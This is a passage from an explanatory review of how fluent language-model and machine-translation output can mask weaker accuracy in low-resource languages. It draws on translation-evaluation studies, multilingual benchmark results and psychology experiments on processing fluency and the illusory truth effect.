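# Does fluent writing hide a language model's weaknesses? How readers judge models in unfamiliar languages

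## Fluency, accuracy and who can check them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write in dozens of languages but learned mostly from English text. In languages with less text online, they tend to know less, reason worse and translate less faithfully. Their sentences in those languages can still be fluent, so a reader who takes fluency as a sign of quality will trust them too much. Researchers in machine translation, psychology and human-computer interaction have each studied parts of this problem, using different methods and sometimes using the same word to mean different things.

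### A mistranslated vaccine notice

In early 2021, the English version of the Virginia Department of Health's website said of the new COVID-19 vaccine that "the vaccine is not required", meaning that nobody would be forced to take it. The Spanish page said "la vacuna no es necesaria", which means "the vaccine is not necessary". KFF Health News' *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine ‘Not Necessary’* reports that the Spanish came from Google Translate. A member of the state's vaccination advisory group heard about the wording from her students at George Mason University, the American Translators Association reported. It stayed up for nearly a month, according to Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*. The department at first defended the wording, and its communications director said that many Spanish speakers read the sentence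 as intended, according to WAVY's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website told Spanish readers they didn't need...*.

The Spanish sentence on the government page is grammatically correct, and someone who reads no English can't check it against the original, even if it is one click away. She can only judge whether the content makes sense, which exposes some errors but not others. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked bilingual volunteers to check machine translations of 20 common hospital instructions. One Armenian version told patients to take an anti-tank missile for pain instead of ibuprofen. No patient would act on that. But a Chinese version of a warning to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, told patients to stop taking soybean, which a patient could do while still taking the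 Coumadin.

Suppose instead that a chatbot wrote the same Spanish sentence in reply to a native speaker who asked whether she needed the vaccine. She can read the answer easily, but there is no source text to compare it with, so to check it she needs medical knowledge or another source she trusts.

A web editor who knows no Spanish can judge less than either woman. He cannot tell whether the sentence is accurate, or even whether it is decent Spanish. When Taira's team made a Farsi worksheet, the software laid it out from left to right instead of right to left, and the first volunteer who saw it could not read it. A clinician who knows no Farsi could have given that sheet to a patient without noticing the error. People who read a little of a language can pick out words and perhaps the gist, but they are poor at judging what sounds natural.

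The students in Virginia presumably read both languages and could compare a sentence with its translation. Most people who depend on machine translation need it because they can't read both languages, so they can't make that comparison.

### Terms

Text fluency is how well-formed and natural a text is in its language, regardless of what it says. Adequacy is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the meaning of its source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a reader can judge fluency largely from the output alone, but needs both the source and the translation to judge adequacy. A perfectly fluent translation may omit a clause or a "not", change a name, or add something that isn't in the source. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020), a study of negation in machine translation, describes systems that drop the negation and others that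 attach it to the wrong part of the sentence.

Gain and colleagues use adequacy in a strict sense, under which a translation should also preserve the source's ambiguity. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. A translation that picks one of them adds information if the target language would have allowed it to stay neutral. The Virginia sentence has a similar fault. "Not required" on a page about vaccination rules means "not compulsory", but "no es necesaria" can mean either that or that the vaccine serves no need. Some readers found the intended meaning, but this is a weak defence because the translation added a second meaning that the English did not suggest.

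Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, call translations that are fluent but not adequate "misleading", because they may lead the reader to a wrong conclusion. Neither fluency nor adequacy requires a text to be true, so a faithful translation of a false leaflet is still fully adequate. A chatbot's answer to a question has no source text to compare it with, so it should be checked for factual accuracy instead.

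Psychologists also use "fluency" to mean how easy a person finds it to take something in. This feeling of ease, called processing fluency, usually rises and falls with the fluency of the text for native readers. For other readers, the two can differ. A beginner in Finnish will find a perfectly written page difficult, but may comfortably read a clumsy, ungrammatical note if it uses only words she knows. Clear print and familiar content also make reading easier, even when the wording stays the same.

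Psychology experiments have found that statements seem truer when they are easier to read, but the experimenters often varied ease through repetition or the look of the print. Their results apply to machine-written text only where the quality of the prose makes it easier to read. That is plausible for native speakers. For beginners, a model's more polished prose may be no easier to read, or may be harder because it uses a richer vocabulary.

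A competence gap is the difference between how well a model does a task in one language and how well it does the same task in another, usually English. The gap tends to be widest in low-resource languages, those with little digital text available for training models. How much text a language has depends only partly on its number of speakers. Romansh has about 40,000 native speakers, but it has some parallel text with German because it is an official language of Switzerland (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019, *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*). Some languages have too little text even to adapt an existing model. For these, *BYOL* (2026), a proposal for bringing new languages into language models, uses software to translate the user's question into English, has an English-centred model answer it, and then uses software to translate the answer back. A user of such a system cannot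 check the facts in the English answer or the translation of that answer into her language.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Neither is the same as belief. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied museum visitors who used imperfect translations. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, they concluded that people who didn't know the source language often relied on the output because they couldn't assess it and had no alternative. People in that position may act on a translation they partly distrust.

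### Where the distinction comes from

Evaluators of machine translation were already scoring intelligibility and fidelity separately in the 1960s. The terms fluency and adequacy came into common use through a series of tests that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the early 1990s. In 1992, panels of three professional translators graded each system's output, but this took 26 minutes a passage and such experts were hard to assemble. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried a faster method with nine people who did not know the source languages. For adequacy, they read a human translation divided into short fragments and judged how much of each fragment's content appeared in the machine translation. For fluency, they judged whether each sentence was well-formed. With a five-point scale, scoring adequacy took 11 minutes a passage and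 scoring fluency took four.

A year later, White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) explained in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* how raters judged fluency separately from adequacy. Fluency raters decide whether a sentence reads like good English without seeing the correct translation, so they don't know whether its content is right. In the 1993 trial, raters had scored adequacy first, so they had already seen a human version of each text when they scored fluency. To avoid this, raters scored fluency first in January 1994.

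The raters could score adequacy without reading French, Spanish or Japanese only because the organisers gave them a translation they could trust. An ordinary user has no such translation, and if she had one, she would read it instead of the machine's.

The January 1994 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, also show what machine translation used to be like. The best system translating from French scored .554 for fluency and .786 for adequacy, and the best from Spanish scored .520 and .719. No system translating from Japanese scored above .223 on either measure. Raters scored fluency by the sentence and adequacy by the fragment, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the best translations from French and Spanish read badly but kept a fair amount of the meaning, and a reader could hardly forget that a machine had written them.

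### Why it became pressing

The statistical systems that dominated until about 2016 assembled translations from phrases found in bilingual text. They often copied unknown words into the output. Müller and colleagues describe a neural translator as a language model of the target language, conditioned on a numerical representation of the source. Neural systems lack the explicit mechanism that statistical systems used to make sure the output covered the whole source sentence. When the source is unlike anything in the training data, a neural system can go on producing good sentences that in effect don't depend on it.

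*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compares how a statistical system and a neural system translated a German sentence saying that police had closed in on a man. The verb, *einkesselte*, was in neither system's training data. The statistical system left it in German, while the neural system wrote that police "stabbed him". The statistical output is ugly, but any reader can see which word it failed to translate.

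They also varied the amount of training text, which matters for low-resource languages. Trained on about 0.4 million words of English and Spanish, the neural system scored 1.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100, while the statistical system scored 16.4. After training on this small amount of text, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With the full 386 million words, the neural system scored higher than the statistical one, 31.1 to 28.4.

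Where there was enough data, neural translation improved on older systems, but it improved fluency more than accuracy. In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017), two annotators marked every error in 100 news sentences translated from English into Croatian. From the older phrase-based system to the neural one, the number of words with fluency errors fell from 641 to 188, while the number with accuracy errors fell only from 369 to 266. Omissions rose from 35 to 49. The neural output had far fewer errors overall, but accuracy errors made up more than half of them, up from a little over a third.

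How often a system translates a whole sentence fluently but wrongly depends heavily on the material. Müller and colleagues trained German-English systems on medical text alone, then tested them on software manuals, law, film subtitles and the Koran, which was a severe test. A single author rated the output and classed 35% of the neural translations as at least partly fluent but inadequate, against 4% of the statistical ones. On medical text, the figure was 2% or less for both. *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) applied an automatic detector to 36 systems that translated TED talks from six languages. It found such output in under 2% of segments in every system, though consistently more often in the neural systems than in the statistical ones. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because a reader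 who has just seen fifty good sentences has little reason to suspect the next one.

Language models show the same pattern on harder material. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested them on crisis and medical text from very low-resource languages. The models invented a great deal when translating from Dinka and Kanuri into English, in many cases the entire set of medical conversations. Some inventions were off topic. Others were on topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and someone who reads only English would struggle to catch those. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested models on the Greek of the ancient physician Galen. It found them broadly reliable for the main claims of an expository text, but prone to serious, well-written errors where technical terms were rare. By contrast, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based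 Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese versions, though the study's translators complained of poor syntax and mishandled medical terms.

### Three questions

Whether fluent writing hides a model's weaknesses breaks down into three questions that researchers can test separately.

In a model's weaker languages, its prose can get worse as fast as its content, which gives readers a warning. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), professional translators scored a neural system's translations of hospital instructions. Its fluency fell from 3.82 out of 5 in Spanish to 2.08 in Somali, where 92% of sections had clinically important errors. Tests that score both the writing and the content of the same outputs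 can settle, language by language, whether fluency outpaces competence, but they don't measure whether readers are fooled.

Readers may take fluency as a sign of accuracy because, as Martindale and Carpuat suggest, they can judge fluency at once, while adequacy affects their trust only if they later learn that a translation was wrong. Psychological experiments can isolate the effect of ease of processing on belief, but they usually use short statements in a language the participants know well. Experiments with readers of translations and users of chatbots are closer to real use, and the better ones record what people do as well as what they say they trust. Bilingual evaluators are a harder test of the idea because they can compare the output with the source. If good prose sways them too, the problem isn't only that readers can't check accuracy. Language models that grade other models' output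 can be tested in the same way.

Two signals might correct a reader's judgment. Software can estimate a translation's quality without a human translation for comparison, and a model can state how confident it is. Either signal is useful only if it stays reliable on fluent errors and in languages the model handles less well. Researchers can measure that reliability without readers, but they need a trial with people to learn whether the signals improve decisions. Unlike laboratory studies, cases from deployed systems can show which errors get past the institutions that publish them, but they seldom record how much harm resulted. In the Virginia case, we know roughly how long the erroneous sentence stayed up, but not how many people read it and decided against the vaccine.

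## How far fluency outruns competence: tests of the models

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text and being adjusted slightly after each guess. Nearly every Swahili sentence uses the same common words and agreement patterns, so even a modest collection of Swahili text gives the model many thousands of chances to learn them. The same collection may contain the correct dose of a particular medicine only once, or not at all. A model trained on it can still continue a sentence about that medicine in decent Swahili, and it will write a number where the dose belongs because a number usually comes next, even if it hasn't learned the correct dose.

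The model may have seen the right dose many times in English, but only part of what it learns in English carries over to other languages. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, found that improving the English training text raised scores on three standard tests in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models from 2024 a set of claims, each with a professional fact-checker's article with the verdict removed. Llama 3.1 8B called 80% of the English claims refuted but only 18% of the Romanian ones, though fact-checkers had refuted at least 90% in both languages. When another model first translated the Romanian claims into English, the figure rose to 51%. In Greek, translation raised it from 25% to 64%. The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, started higher in Romanian and Greek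 and gained less from translation.

The models were given the evidence, so these losses probably have more to do with reading and reasoning than with missing facts. The scores also count only how often a model answered "refuted", so they don't distinguish accepting a false claim from saying the evidence was insufficient, which would be a much safer mistake.

### M-GATE: judging grammar

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) is the broadest recent test of how well models command a language, as opposed to performing tasks in it. It covers 53 models and 30 languages, from English and German to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Many of the models were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 82 configurations. One task tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains an error. The other tests whether the meaning of an English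 sentence survives translation into another language and back.

For the grammar task, three professional linguists per language wrote sentences that test points of grammar English lacks. In one Finnish example, "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"), the case ending is wrong and the last word should be "Thaimaahan". A sentence qualified only if at least two of five mid-range models misjudged it. The linguists then checked each other's sentences and threw out about one in six. From the rest, the team took the hardest for each language, 50 with errors and 50 without. The model is given one sentence at a time and must answer yes or no to whether the sentence has any grammar or spelling issues.

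The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares a model's answers with the right ones and corrects for luck:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here TP is the number of faulty sentences the model flags, TN the number of correct sentences it passes, FP the number of correct sentences it flags, and FN the number of faulty sentences it passes. A perfect model scores +1, a model that is always wrong scores −1, and a model that guesses scores about 0. A model that gives every sentence the same answer also scores 0.

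The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored an average of 0.36 across languages. It flagged 78% of the faulty sentences, but also wrongly flagged 42% of the correct ones. Claude Fable 5 was the only other model to score above 0.3. Even at their best settings, 29 of the 53 models scored at or below chance.

The models leaned slightly toward accepting sentences. Half the sentences had an error, but the models reported one 45% of the time. On average, they caught 44% of the faulty sentences and passed 54% of the correct ones. Similarly, the linguists found it harder in most languages to write a correct sentence that models would reject than a faulty one that models would accept.

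Burkert and colleagues suggest that training text explains part of this. Many of the items copy mistakes that native speakers often make, so the same mistakes are common in the training text. A model that predicts such text well will treat them as normal.

### What the grammar scores support

Burkert and colleagues conclude that writing a language fluently and understanding it well enough to judge it are different abilities. The near-chance grammar scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the team deliberately chose sentences that models get wrong. That selection pushes scores toward zero, or below zero when a model makes the same mistakes as the five used for screening. The team also tested models on sentences that the linguists had approved but nobody had picked for difficulty. On those, the models reached an MCC of 0.68 to 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest. So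 the better models recognise most ordinary errors but fail on a set of unusual ones chosen to be difficult.

We also don't know how well people would do. The paper opens with a Finnish error that a child would catch, but its instructions steered the linguists toward mistakes that native speakers and learners often make, and many educated adults might miss those too. The team lists a human baseline as future work.

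M-GATE also doesn't measure fluency, and nobody rated the models' own writing, so we can't use its results to work out how far fluency exceeds competence. A model may also use a construction correctly and still fail to notice when someone else gets it wrong. The grammar scores matter most where a model checks text, as a proofreader or as a judge of other models' output.

All three authors work for TrainAI, part of RWS, which sells translation and other language services and so stands to benefit from a finding that models still need linguists. Outsiders also cannot rerun the test, because the test sentences are kept private to keep them out of training data. But the authors published the 0.94 result themselves, and it limits their main claim more than anything else in the paper. They also checked whether the choice of screening models had distorted the ranking, and found that it had lowered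 the scores of Meta's, DeepSeek's and xAI's models but barely changed Google's or OpenAI's.

### M-GATE: keeping the meaning

The translation task is more directly relevant to what readers can trust. A model translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages, then translates its own output back in a separate request, without seeing the original. Three language models from different companies compare the result with the original and score how much of the meaning remains. On a sample of 300, their average score correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional linguists. The main results cover the 50 hardest sentences and are reported on a scale from 0 to 1.

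Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88 and French 0.87, while Guarani scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. Languages with more web text generally scored higher. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used for training, was 0.86. It was about as strong among Indo-European languages as among others, so resemblance to English doesn't fully explain the pattern. Maltese was an exception, scoring around 0.74 though it makes up only about 0.003% of the archive. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to its status as an official EU language, which brings institutional support and carefully translated text.

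The penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking. The average for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 among the oldest models in the set (2024) to 0.51 among the newest (mid-2026), and the best recent models reached about 0.74. High-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. The trend is based on different models, few of them from before 2025, so its starting point is uncertain.

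Round-trip translation is an indirect measure. Errors on the way out and on the way back can cancel, and a model might write poor Fijian that it can decode but a Fijian speaker can't. None of the judges, human or machine, saw the text in between. When the team looked for harder sentences and tried them on a strong model, it handled numbers, dates and idioms almost perfectly. It did worst at keeping track of who did what. "She dismissed his concerns" would come back as "the concerns were dismissed", which reads so naturally that someone who sees only the translation has no reason to suspect that a person has dropped out of it.

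Grammar and translation scores were only moderately correlated across models, at 0.56, so a single "multilingual ability" score would hide differences between the two skills. OpenAI's GPT-5 family translated among the best and did poorly on grammar, while Mistral's models did the reverse. Reasoning before answering improved translation in all 27 comparisons, but it cut the grammar score of xAI's Grok 4.20 from 0.20 to nearly zero.

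### Facts by language

A model that preserves meaning well can still give wrong answers of its own. *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026), a study of question answering in Burmese and Armenian, defines hallucination as fluent, plausible output that is false or made up. This definition includes the fluency that can hide errors, but most tests of factual accuracy score only whether the answer is true.

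In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 54 school-level questions, such as what causes ocean tides. Bilingual evaluators checked each answer for the key words a right answer needs, such as "moon" and "gravity" for the question about tides. The smaller model's answers contained 94% of the key words in English, 51% in Hindi and 27% in Hebrew. The larger model's contained 97% in English, 87% in Farsi, 77% in Hindi and 69% in Hebrew.

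The ratings for wrong information, which run from 1 (nothing incorrect) to 3 (clearly incorrect), show a milder problem. The larger model scored 1.09 in English, 1.06 in Farsi and 1.13 in Hindi, so in Farsi and Hindi it mostly left things out without adding falsehoods. Its Hebrew answers were worse, at 1.44, and the smaller model's Hebrew answers scored 1.93 and included a lot of padding. The evaluators searched for the key words in Google Translate's English versions of the answers, so the translation may account for some of the missing words.

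A larger study seems to point the other way. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They tested 12 open models and found smaller differences between languages than they had expected.

That is a fair summary for some of the models and languages. People checked answers to 100 of the questions in each language and judged 73% of Gemma 2 27B's answers truthful in both English and Spanish, and 62% in Basque. But Llama 3 8B fell from 67% in English to 34% in Basque, and the much larger Llama 3 70B fell from 67% to 48%. The two studies agree reasonably well that the gap is small for a strong model in a language with plenty of text, and large for a weak model in a language with little.

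The people checking the answers also noted whether each one was informative, meaning that it offered some content rather than declining to comment. Llama 3 8B's answers were informative 98% of the time in English and 88% in Basque, but they were true only about half as often in Basque as in English. The model hardly ever declined to answer, which would have been a sign that it was out of its depth.

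### How large the gap is in 2026

The Llama and Gemma models in these factual tests date from 2024, and the gap has closed quickly since. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document on the model's safety and capabilities, reports scores on school science questions of 94.8% in English, 86.5% in Swahili and 65.8% in Yoruba, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers. Anthropic first included tests of the gap between English and low-resource languages in a system card in February 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

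Anthropic's *Multilingual support* now lists its current models' scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model, gets 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba and at least 99% in each of the 13 other languages listed. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, gets 87.0% in Yoruba and 94.0% in Swahili. In October 2025, an earlier version listed between 46% and 79% for Yoruba, depending on the model. That version used a different translation of the exam, so the comparison is rough, but the translation alone does not explain such a large change.

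On this kind of test, the best models have almost no gap left in widely spoken languages. Smaller and cheaper models still have one, and reporting their scores as percentages of their English scores makes it look smaller than it is. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English. If its Yoruba score is 87% of that, it answers about 78% correctly, so its errors more than double, from 10 in 100 to 22. If its Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score, its errors rise from 10 in 100 to about 11.

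Anthropic also ran the exam with the models set to reason as long as they can, which many everyday products don't do. Yoruba is the least-resourced language on Anthropic's list. M-GATE includes languages with much less text, down to 0.0001% of the web archive, and even the best models lose a good deal of meaning in those languages.

### What multiple-choice tests leave out

In a multiple-choice exam, the model reads a question and picks a letter, so the score doesn't measure how well it writes.

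In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English web text that had been machine-translated into other languages. They used three translation systems of different quality. In Swedish, the only language for which they trained a model on each system's output, the three models were indistinguishable on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests. The researchers then had models finish 100 sentences in each of five languages and asked a language model which continuations were more fluent. The resulting ranking matched native speakers' ranking of the translation systems. The models had picked up the stiffness of their training text, which the standard tests could not detect.

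The same kind of test can also hide false content. In a multiple-choice test, Calvo Figueras and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the true answers on a list. Six chat-tuned models averaged 57.7 in English and 51.7 in Basque, a gap of six points. When the same models wrote their own answers and a specially trained judge model graded them, the averages were 76.5 and 55.1, a gap of 21 points. The judge model's grades also agreed with human grades much better than the multiple-choice scores did. Recognising a true statement in a list is easier than producing one, and a chatbot has to write its own answers.

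Many multilingual exams are also translations of English ones, so they cover topics that English texts discuss. Idahl and colleagues found that models trained on translated text beat models trained on native text by about 15% on standard tests. But among the tests written by Norwegians, models trained on native Norwegian text did better on two of the most local ones, which covered idiom completion and quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The translated text came from better-filtered sources, which may explain its lead on the standard tests but not the Norwegian results. Some knowledge is rare in English texts, so a model could carry over everything it learned in English and still lack it. A high Global-MMLU score in Yoruba therefore shows that a model can answer an international exam in Yoruba, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can answer what a Yoruba speaker in Ibadan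 might ask.

Some languages don't appear in these tests. M-GATE covers only languages with a settled written standard, so it excludes Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts.

### When bad writing gives a warning

Clumsy prose can warn a reader that the content is weak too, but few tests score both on the same model. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) scored both in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, where they trained models to refuse harmful requests in 12 European languages and checked that this didn't damage their other abilities. They had a language model grade the fluency of replies to 50 everyday writing prompts per language, and they ran Global-MMLU where a version existed. Before this training, Meta's standard Llama 3.1 models scored as follows.

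| Model | Language | Fluency (1–5) | Global-MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 4.23 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Polish | 3.23 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lithuanian | 2.13 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | English | 4.77 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Polish | 4.53 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Lithuanian | 3.53 | 62 |

The small model's Lithuanian prose is poor enough that it can alert readers to the model's weakness in the language. Its exam score is also poor, given that guessing among four options would yield 25%. Its Latvian prose is even worse, at 1.69, although it almost always replies in Latvian rather than English. The hospital translations into Somali that Martos and colleagues studied were also badly written and full of serious errors.

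The large model is almost equally fluent in Polish and English, but it gets 28% of the exam questions wrong in Polish, against 19% in English. A Polish reader would see clean prose and have no way of telling that the model makes almost 50% more errors than it does in English.

These fluency scores are rough. The grader is a language model and may not judge Lithuanian well. It gave the small model 4.23 for English but a perfect 5.00 to a version of the same model altered to stop it refusing requests, which suggests that differences of half a point don't mean much. The drop from 4.23 to 2.13 is too large to dismiss for that reason. The Polish comparison depends only on the large model writing Polish about as well as English, and the grader gave similar scores for German, Spanish and Portuguese. Fluency and exam scores also come from different tasks, so they don't show whether a particular wrong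 answer was well written.

From the small Llama to the large one, the gap between English and Polish exam scores shrank from 16 points to 9, while the gap in fluency almost disappeared. If this pattern holds more widely, a improved model can lose the awkward phrasing that warns readers of its weaknesses while still performing worse in that language than in English. The strongest current models have nearly closed the exam gap in the languages for which laboratories report results. Fluent but unreliable text is therefore likely to come from cheaper models in mid-sized languages and from the best models in languages that few tests cover. No one has yet published fluency and accuracy scores side by side for the best models in the smallest languages.

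Developers can also remove the warning sign of clumsy writing without improving the model's knowledge. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a separate model to translate each prompt into English and the reply back into the user's language. This made the small Llama's replies in low-resource languages more fluent and grammatical. The researchers did not test whether it made the answers more accurate.

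## Ease of reading and belief: psychological experiments

A model that writes fluently in a language but is otherwise weak in it will mislead readers only if fluent writing makes them more likely to believe what they read. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the broader question of whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to take in. In most of their experiments, people read or hear single sentences of trivia, some of which the experimenter has made easier to take in, and rate how true each one seems.

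### The theory

People don't have time to check most of the claims they meet, so they also judge by cues such as how easy a claim is to process. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, explain how this might work. A statement can be easier to process because it is clearly printed, because it rhymes, or because the person has met it before. She feels the ease but doesn't trace it to its cause, and she takes it as a sign that the statement is true because, in her experience, true statements have usually been easier to process. Schwarz (2020) reviews similar effects of ease on judgments of popularity, trust, risk and beauty.

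*When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) describes earlier experiments in which people stopped relying on a feeling of ease once they had another explanation for it. Those experiments concerned judgments other than truth, such as how assertive people thought they were. If the same holds for truth, readers who keep in mind that a chatbot writes smoothly about everything have such an explanation, and should give the smoothness less weight.

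### Repetition

The oldest evidence comes from studies of repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible statements, on politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, that few college students would know to be true or false. The true statements included "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and the false ones included "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether or not they were true, while ratings of the others stayed flat. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

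Psychologists usually report the size of such an effect as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, which covered 70 studies and put the effect of repetition at 0.49. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement picked at random would get a higher rating than a new one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

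In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed 51 Americans trivia statements between one and nine times each. A week later, the participants rated the truth of those statements and some new ones from 1 to 6. Statements they had seen before averaged 4.49, and new ones averaged 3.76. The first showing raised ratings the most, and each further showing added less. Ratings followed the same pattern in a second experiment with up to 27 showings.

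The effect also persists under conditions that one might expect to prevent it. Hassan and Barber list studies in which it appeared after delays of minutes, weeks or months, and with fake headlines and rumours as well as trivia. It occurs when participants know the source is unreliable, and even when a statement contradicts something they know, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard".

Repetition might increase belief through memory instead of ease. A person may recall seeing a claim before and reason that a claim she keeps seeing is probably true. Reber and Unkelbach accept that this happens, but they cite a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues as evidence that it doesn't fully explain the effect. Participants heard some statements from a man and others from a woman, and the experimenters told them that everything one speaker said was false. Later, participants called that speaker's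 statements true more often than new statements. If they had remembered who the speaker was, they would have had good reason to call those statements false.

In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl used a statistical model to separate these two routes. They concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret this ease. In one of their experiments, which Reber and Unkelbach describe, 71 students judged the truth of 120 difficult statements, half of which they had seen 30 minutes earlier. They called 59% of the repeated statements true, so ease only partly determined their judgments.

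### Judging accuracy at first reading

People can avoid the illusory-truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer, if they think about accuracy when they first read a statement. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) had 527 people read 60 statements about products from invented brands, most of them labelled as either advertising or the result of a scientific study. After some arithmetic, the participants rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated statements as truer, whether 20% or 60% of what they had read was advertising. In a second experiment, participants had to judge the truth of each statement on first reading, and they later rated new statements as highly as repeated ones.

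Judging accuracy at first reading removed the advantage that repetition gives, but it could not help participants know whether an invented shampoo works. The benefit may also fade. In Hasher and colleagues' 1977 experiment, participants judged truth in every session, including the first, and repeated statements still gained in rated truth. Those sessions were two weeks apart, while in Bell and colleagues' first experiment less than a minute of arithmetic typically separated reading from rating. The delay may explain the difference, though the experiments also used different statements and participants.

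### Colour, rhyme and surprise

If ease itself makes claims believable, making a statement easier to read should make it more believable too. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", once each. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the harder ones true at chance level and the easier ones true significantly more often.

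This result has strongly influenced the theory because participants couldn't have remembered statements they had never seen. But the effect is small. Silva and colleagues report *d* = 0.13, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, an easy statement would score higher than a hard one about 54% of the time. They also cite an experiment by Parks and Toth (2006) with easy and difficult lettering, which found no overall effect of legibility, only an interaction with another factor, at *d* = 0.12.

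Ease of reading seems to matter more when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach describe work by Hansen and colleagues (2008) in which easy statements seemed especially true when they followed a run of harder ones. Silva and colleagues give that effect as *d* = 0.51. An older memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams shows how expectation might produce this effect. People read real words, invented words that are easy to pronounce, such as HENSION, and awkward ones such as STOFWUS. They read the real words fastest, but they were most likely to think wrongly that they had seen words like HENSION before. People expect real words to be easy to read, but they were surprised when an invented word read easily, and they mistook that surprise for familiarity.

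This may limit the effect of a chatbot's good prose, because a user who has read a hundred smooth answers expects the next one to be smooth too. On this account, smoothness should most influence people who expect bad writing, such as speakers of a small language who are used to poor translation software.

Rhyme is closer to the quality of a text than print colour or repetition, because it changes the wording. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), whose experiment Reber and Unkelbach also describe, found that people thought sayings such as "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than versions that don't rhyme, such as "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". The second version is also stilted and unfamiliar, so natural phrasing may explain the result as much as rhyme does.

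### Learning that ease means falsehood

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) argued that people learn to associate ease with truth because true statements are usually the easier ones, and that they could learn the opposite if false statements were usually easier. To test this, he trained participants on statements that were obviously true, such as that a day has 24 hours, or obviously false, such as that aluminium is heavier than gold. In one condition, all the true statements appeared in high contrast and all the false ones in low contrast. In another, he swapped the contrasts, so the false statements were easier to read.

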